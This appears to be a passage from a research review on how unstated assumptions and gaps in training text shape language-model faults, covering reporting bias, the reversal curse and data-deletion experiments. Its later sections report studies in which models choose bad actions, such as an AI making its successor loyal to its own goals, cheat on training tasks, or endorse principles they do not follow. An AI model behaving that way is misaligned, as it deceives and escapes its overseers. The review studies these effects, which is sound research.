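The system represents this reasoning as rules about facts and rules about mentions. Reporters tend to mention facts, and what they mention is true. When they mention a fact that implies another, they tend to leave out the second. They also add a fact when leaving it out would mislead readers. For example, they write "an Egyptian-born Canadian" because readers would otherwise assume that the man was an Egyptian citizen.

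Each rule $j$ has a weight $w_j$. A possible combination of facts and mentions, $\omega$, has the probability

$$P(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\, n_j(\omega)\Big),$$

where $n_j(\omega)$ is the number of times the combination satisfies the rule. Since the stories contain only mentions, the program has to guess the unmentioned facts. It makes a guess using the current weights, adjusts the weights to fit, and repeats until they stop changing. Candidate rules that don't help end up with weights near zero.

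Sorower and colleagues compared this with a model that treats omitted facts as missing at random:

| What the model had to recover | With rules for omission | Missing at random |
|---|---|---|
| American football games (share reconstructed) | 100% | 50% |
| A missing citizenship (probability given to the right answer) | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| A missing birthplace (same) | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| A ship's missing owner country (same) | 1.000 | 0.459 |
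| A ship's missing flag country (same) | 1.000 | 0.519 |

Football suits the method well because if one team won, the other lost, so reporters can safely leave out half of the result. In the 55 test games, 98% of the reports gave either the winner or the loser but not both, compared with the 48% expected if reporters left out facts at random.

The method can also handle very sparse reports. In a test with real games and artificial reports, the program trained on 235 reports, none of them complete, and correctly filled in 41% of new games whose reports were equally sparse. But it learned that the home team always wins, when home teams only tend to win.

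The ship results are less convincing. Ships often fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, and a reporter may leave out a Panamanian flag because readers won't care about it. The system treats every missing flag country as a sign that the two countries match, and Sorower and colleagues don't describe checking the missing countries against a shipping register. A probability of 1.000 is therefore too high. In terms of the earlier distinction, the rules account for facts left out because they are obvious, but not for facts left out because they are uninteresting.

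### Sizes and weights from verbs

Hardly anyone writes that a house is bigger than a person, but people do write that someone entered a house. In *VERB PHYSICS*, Forbes and Choi (2017) used such sentences to infer which of two things is larger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster.

Their system tries to work out together how two objects compare, such as a person and a basketball, and what a verb implies about the objects it relates. For example, "x threw y" implies that x is usually larger and heavier than y. If a large collection of text pairs "person" and "basketball" with "threw" more often than chance would predict, the system links the two questions, so that an answer to one supports the same answer to the other. Further links connect similar words, and can connect size with weight.

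The links are deliberately weak. If the system knows that people are larger than basketballs, one link gives a 70% chance that throwers are larger than what they throw, 10% that the two are about equal and 20% that throwers are smaller. A second known pair, such as a person and a stone, multiplies these chances by themselves. After dividing by the new total, the chance that throwers are larger is

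$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 91\%.$$

Forbes and Choi asked crowd workers about 813 verb patterns and 3,656 pairs of objects, and kept the answers on which at least two of three workers agreed. The system received a few of these answers to start with and had to predict others. These are the percentages it got right on the test set:

| Method | Verbs, size | Verbs, weight | Objects, size | Objects, weight |
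|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 35 | 35 | 51 | 55 |
| Word vectors alone | 55 | 55 | 71 | 67 |
| Linked system, 5% of the other puzzle's answers | 55 | 55 | 68 | 70 |
| Linked system, 20% of the other puzzle's answers | 74 | 71 | 75 | 76 |

With 5% of the other puzzle's answers, the linked system was no better than word vectors overall. It did better only with 20%, which for the verbs meant answers about 733 pairs of objects. So people supplied some of the sizes, and the text showed which verbs and objects they applied to. This is still valuable because a few hundred answers about objects improved predictions for verbs that nobody had labelled.

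Some errors came from verbs with several uses. Reading "PERSON stopped the car with the brake" like "stopped the fly with the jar" leads to the conclusion that the brake outweighs the car. Similarly, a country can "contain" a revolution, which has no size.

### Asking a language model for the assumptions

The hand-written patterns aren't needed with a language model, since anyone can ask it what a passage takes for granted. An easier task for the model is to judge a presupposition that someone else has already identified.

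Atwell and colleagues gave six open models three sets of sentences that people had already judged. On everyday sentences with ten kinds of presupposition, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.52. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of a system's answers that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A score of 0.52 is poor, given that random guessing among three answers would score at most about a third. On the other two sets, the best models ranked sentences much as people did, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.82. Scores varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, and worked examples usually helped.

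All six models' answers correlated less with people's when the subject of the sentence was female. For Mixtral, the correlation was 0.45 for female subjects and 0.72 for male ones. The female and male subjects appeared in different sentences, so Atwell and colleagues also tried changing only the subject, using GPT-3. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.43 when the subject was "someone", 0.14 when it was "a man", and 0.10 when it was "a woman". Most of the drop came from naming either gender, and people had only judged the version with "someone", so the GPT-3 result is weak evidence of a bias against women.

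Listing what a sentence implies is harder. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, to do this for 30 short English passages. Depending on the model and the type of passage, between 86% and 97% of the models' statements were ones most readers would have kept. These figures include statements of what the passages said outright as well as what they implied.

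Readers also added many statements of their own. For passages about social situations, GPT-4o mini produced a median of 6 statements and readers added 16. Many of the added statements were preconditions, things that must already be true for an event to happen, which writers tend to take for granted. The comparison sets a high standard for the models, because the additions came from groups of readers and a single person might also have missed most of them.

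Systems score better on narrower tasks. *HiddenLens* (2026) describes a system that looks for hidden assumptions in software requirements. For instance, a requirement to alert a doctor at once assumes that a doctor is on duty. In a human evaluation, the system had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78. Other researchers can check only part of the paper's data, a synthetic set of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions.

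Another way to check an argument with a missing premise is to use logic. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses DeepSeek v3.2 to supply the premises in one to three steps, then translates them into logical formulas. A formula can show that a premise would complete the argument, but not that the author had it in mind, because several different premises might complete the same argument.

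### When the detector shares the assumption

Language models are trained on the same body of text whose assumptions they are supposed to find. A model that assumes the school year starts in September may not list that as an assumption when a text relies on it. Models can still find some assumptions, because the training text also contains complaints from outsiders. Australians have often pointed out online that Christmas falls in summer for them, so a model can learn that a snowy Christmas is an assumption. The hardest assumptions to find are those nobody has challenged in writing. Searching for "but" has the same weakness, since it only works if a writer has written about an exception.

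A test can also be circular when the model being tested wrote the reference answers. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) tests how well models find the unstated assumptions in generated program code, using 676 reference assumptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.88 against them, while two other models scored 0.77. The paper warns that GPT-4o's score may be inflated because it wrote the references. GPT-4o may also be better at the task, and only references from another source could separate the two explanations. Using a different model to write the references helps, but two models trained on much the same web pages can still miss the same assumptions.

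Human annotators can have those blind spots too. Suppose a text relies on ten assumptions, local annotators notice six, and a model finds five of those six. Its recall measured against the annotations is 83%, even though it found only half of the ten assumptions.

Comparing two groups of readers gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. If they notice things independently, the total number of assumptions is about

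$$\frac{\text{number found by A} \times \text{number found by B}}{\text{number found by both}}.$$

If local annotators find six unstated assumptions in a text and a second local group finds five, all among those six, the estimated total is six, which suggests that nothing is missing. If the second group is from another country and only three of its five are among the six, the estimate is ten. Readers from the same place tend to notice the same assumptions, so their overlap makes the list look more complete than it is.

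Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how much readers from outside a writer's culture help to find what the writer left unstated. De Santis and colleagues note that interpretations can depend on a reader's background, but they didn't compare their student volunteers, who came from various countries, by nationality. A simple experiment would give the same local news stories to readers from the writer's town and from abroad, and ask both groups what they would need to know to follow the stories. Local readers should then check each item the outsiders list, because outsiders would misread some passages and list things the writer never assumed.

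Other checks don't need readers. Someone can run a program on dates written in another country's format, compare an inferred frequency with a survey, or state an assumption openly and ask the model about it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) words the same false claim at five strengths, from a neutral request to verify that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile to a demand for a report confirming it. If a model rejects the claim in the neutral version but writes the report anyway, it has the right fact and fails to apply it. If it accepts the claim in both, it probably has the fact wrong, and asking it to list the text's assumptions is unlikely to reveal this one.

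## Testing whether a gap in the data causes a fault in the model

Suppose a corpus hardly mentions a small town, and a model trained on that corpus names the wrong mayor. The gap is the most obvious explanation, but there are others. Facts about small towns may be hard to learn for another reason, such as several towns sharing a name. Later training may have created the fault, for instance by rewarding the model for guessing. Later training can also hide a fault that the model learned from its corpus, and the fault then reappears when somebody trains the model further.

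The best way to test whether a gap in the data causes a fault in the model is to change the gap, keep everything else the same, and see whether the fault changes. That means training a model again, which is expensive, so researchers often settle for weaker evidence.

### Counting the documents behind each fact

The easiest method is to check whether models do worse on facts that appear less often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large question sets. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around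 10,000.

A document that mentions both names may still not help answer the question. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Counting irrelevant documents usually weakens the measured relationship rather than creating a false one, so accuracy may depend on relevant text even more than the counts suggest.

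Questions about obscure things may just be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately human annotators answered the same questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy shows that the answers are easy to find on a page, not that they are easy to remember.

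Fame is another possible explanation, since a model may do well on Dante because it has read so much about him in general. The number of documents that mention just one of the two names did predict accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that models need text connecting the two.

### Estimating a document's influence

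Influence functions estimate what would happen to a model's answer if one training document counted slightly more. For a document $z$ and an answer $a$, the estimate is

$$I(z, a) = \nabla_\theta \log p(a)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p(z)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the document more probable, and $\nabla_\theta \log p(a)$ is the same for the answer. If the two directions largely agree, learning the document also makes the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for some directions being easier to move in than others. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

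An estimate of a document's influence on the model is better evidence than a search for matching text, because a document can contain the answer and still have had little effect. But the estimate covers only a small change in the weight of one document. If a thousand pages state the same fact, each has little influence, since the model would learn the fact from the other 999 anyway, yet deleting all of them could remove the fact from the model. A document that nobody wrote has no score, so to study an omission this way, someone would have to write the missing text and estimate the effect of adding it.

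### Deleting the documents and training again

Controlled retraining compares two models whose training text differs in one chosen respect, as with the rewritten mathematics pages for Llama and the extra counting questions for LLaVA. Kandpal and colleagues tested their correlation this way. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. Then they took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to them and trained a second model on the rest.

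The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, so deleting the documents made little difference there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's accuracy on common facts depends on the documents that mention them. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, the subject of the paper, because the first model answered too few questions about them correctly for the second to do much worse.

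The deletions also removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline affects those questions too. It would be better to subtract the decline on questions they hadn't touched:

$$\text{effect} = \text{drop on targeted questions} - \text{drop on untouched questions}.$$

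If accuracy fell from 60% to 35% on the targeted questions and from 60% to 56% on the others (invented figures), the deletions would account for 21 points of the 25-point drop on the targeted questions. Another good control is a third model trained after deleting the same amount of text at random.

### A phrase the model had never seen

Misra and Mahowald included that control in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They studied an odd English construction, "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. Their corpus of 100 million words was small enough to train many models on, three for each version of the text.

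Misra and Mahowald made four faulty versions of each test phrase by swapping the adjective and the number ("a five beautiful days") or by dropping the article, the adjective or the number. A model passed only if it rated the correct phrase above all four, after an adjustment for how common the words are. They put the chance of passing by guessing at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. That looks too low, because a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time.

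Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the tests. The researchers then searched the corpus for the construction, deleted all 2,448 examples they found, and added other text to keep the corpus the same size. Models trained on this version still passed 47%, well above chance by either calculation. The search may have missed a few examples, but a further experiment suggested that even 300 remaining examples would have made almost no difference.

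To find out how the models learned a phrase they had never seen, Misra and Mahowald also deleted related constructions from the corpus. Without phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which also treat a plural as a single unit, the models gave the unseen construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Deleting a much larger amount of random text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look like the closest relatives, made almost no difference. The related constructions mattered less when the corpus contained examples of the construction itself.

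In another version, the researchers replaced every example with a scrambled one like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed only 37% of the tests on the scrambled pattern, though it appeared in the text more than 2,000 times. They passed about 43% of the tests on the real construction, which never appeared in the text.

A model may still get something right that never appears in its training text if it follows from patterns elsewhere in the text, as in grammar. Absence is a much more serious problem for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

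### Facts stated in one direction only

Text can also state a fact often in one order and rarely in the other. Many pages about Tom Cruise name his mother, but few start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time.

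GPT-4's training data isn't public, so this comparison can't show that word order was the cause. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models with only pretraining showed the same imbalance, which makes that explanation less likely.

For a controlled test, the researchers invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*." They randomly assigned each fact to appear with the name first, the description first, or in both orders, and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it for names, with questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. In that case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, other settings and a bigger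 dataset didn't help.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that some facts are harder than others. A model can easily answer the reverse question when "A is B" is in its prompt, so poor logic doesn't explain the fault either.

Fine-tuning is a short round of training on a finished model, so the reversal curse might not also occur in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions and found it in pretraining, and in translation too. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found it in models trained from scratch on artificial text.

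Later work traces the fault to the combination of one-way text and the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

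Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their original order. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only on forward text with the same amount of computation.

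Such fixes seem to add the missing direction without giving the model a more general grasp of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if the model has to predict the name itself during training. Their measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries. If a model stored both directions as one entry, it would need to see the fact in only one order.

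Some reversed questions are also unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, "Anna is a dentist" doesn't justify answering "Anna" when someone asks who their dentist is.

### Text about AI systems

Much of the writing about AI on the web, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text after a word filter had removed most mentions of AI. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents,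 about 1% of the training data, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. These are the percentages of cases in which each model chose the bad action, before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second:

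| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good AI had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is much weaker. The model trained on ordinary text was already close to choosing at random, which would give 50%, and adding bad examples brought it to 51%. The bad examples had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

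Filtering reduced bad choices, but the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including neutral writing about AI. The filtered model may have behaved better because it hadn't read about bad AI systems, or because it knew less about AI and judged each scenario on other grounds. Removing only the negative documents would distinguish between these explanations.

### What was left after post-training

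Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training on example conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad action in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text, so the benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. The harm from extra bad examples disappeared, and the model trained on them now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Anyone who tested only the finished models would have concluded that bad examples improve a model's behaviour.

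Post-training may have hidden some of the difference. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* says that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards the rates they had before post-training.

The timing of the added documents seemed to matter little. After post-training, the model that saw the good documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, chose it 15.2% of the time. With one run per version, this two-point difference could easily be chance.

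OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication on a commercial model. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on selected text. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from Tice and colleagues. They then trained these copies and an unaltered one with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

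The three models ranked in the expected order on the original scenarios, though the differences between them were smaller than before. On most tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the unaltered copy. On tasks where the models acted on their own, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment, good or bad, may make a model more alert to it. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

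This result is a strong reason not to apply the drop from 45% to 9% to deployed assistants. Writers on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly argue that pretraining influences a model's alignment less than later training does.

Other kinds of document may work better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic says that both kinds of document improved behaviour in tests that didn't resemble them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the models are closed.

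In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents, evaluating the text against a set of written values. With the same post-training, models trained on these comments from the start chose better actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only at the end. The advantage grew from about 4 points to 19 when the researchers increased model size from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and training data from 100 to 500 billion tokens. Timing had only a small effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because that paper's documents mostly describe what AI systems do, whereas these comments show how an assistant should reason. The benefit also depended on post-training that matched the comments.

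### How little it takes to override

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which the effect fails. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one version, the clerks follow a charter for sharing the work fairly, and in another they pick the cheapest crew.

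The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments where both principles led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they led to different ones. The largest model, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew instead, it followed the charter 13% of the time. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily in conversation, so asking it about its principles wouldn't have revealed the change.

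Midtraining on the charter also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never used. On two such rules, it raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples of those rules with general descriptions.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also found that what models say can differ from what they do. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can start to misbehave more widely, and the researchers tried to prevent this by training models on documents that present such cheating as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of cheating, but still misbehaved widely once they had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can predictably create new associations but does not easily replace existing ones. That would explain why models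 easily learn invented charters, and it suggests that filling a gap may be easier than correcting a distortion.

### From small models to closed ones

Each training run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips and produced a model well behind the leading ones. Nobody outside the large companies can retrain a frontier model, so other researchers need to know which results from small models also hold for frontier models.

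An experiment on a small model can show that a type of gap can cause a type of fault, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a larger model. The reversal curse was equally severe in GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which is a good reason to expect it in other models trained the same way. By contrast, the colour errors in small text-only models mostly disappeared in large ones, and the benefit of Minder and colleagues' early comments grew with model size. Results from a single size can't distinguish these cases, so researchers with a fixed budget would often learn more from three small models of different sizes than from one model as large as they can afford.

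Differences in post-training are a bigger problem than differences in model size. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining the same model on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points when followed by a form of reinforcement learning. Commercial developers use far more reinforcement learning than academic groups and publish few details of it.

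With a closed corpus, outsiders also can't be sure that the gap exists, though open corpora offer some evidence. Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by the number of relevant documents in each of five open corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in all five is therefore probably rare in any corpus drawn from the web. This reasoning fails for licensed or synthetic text, which developers may have added because the web had too little on a subject.

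One test that works on any model is to put the missing text in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it can use the information, and the fault lies in what it learned or can recall. Models that show the reversal curse pass this test. If the model still fails, more documents stating the fact are unlikely to help. The test can't show whether the corpus lacked the text or the model failed to learn it.

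Developers could settle much of this by adding the text late in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did, and then applying their full post-training to models trained with and without it. OpenAI's experiment came close to this, but it left out safety training, so it doesn't show whether the documents would have affected a finished product.
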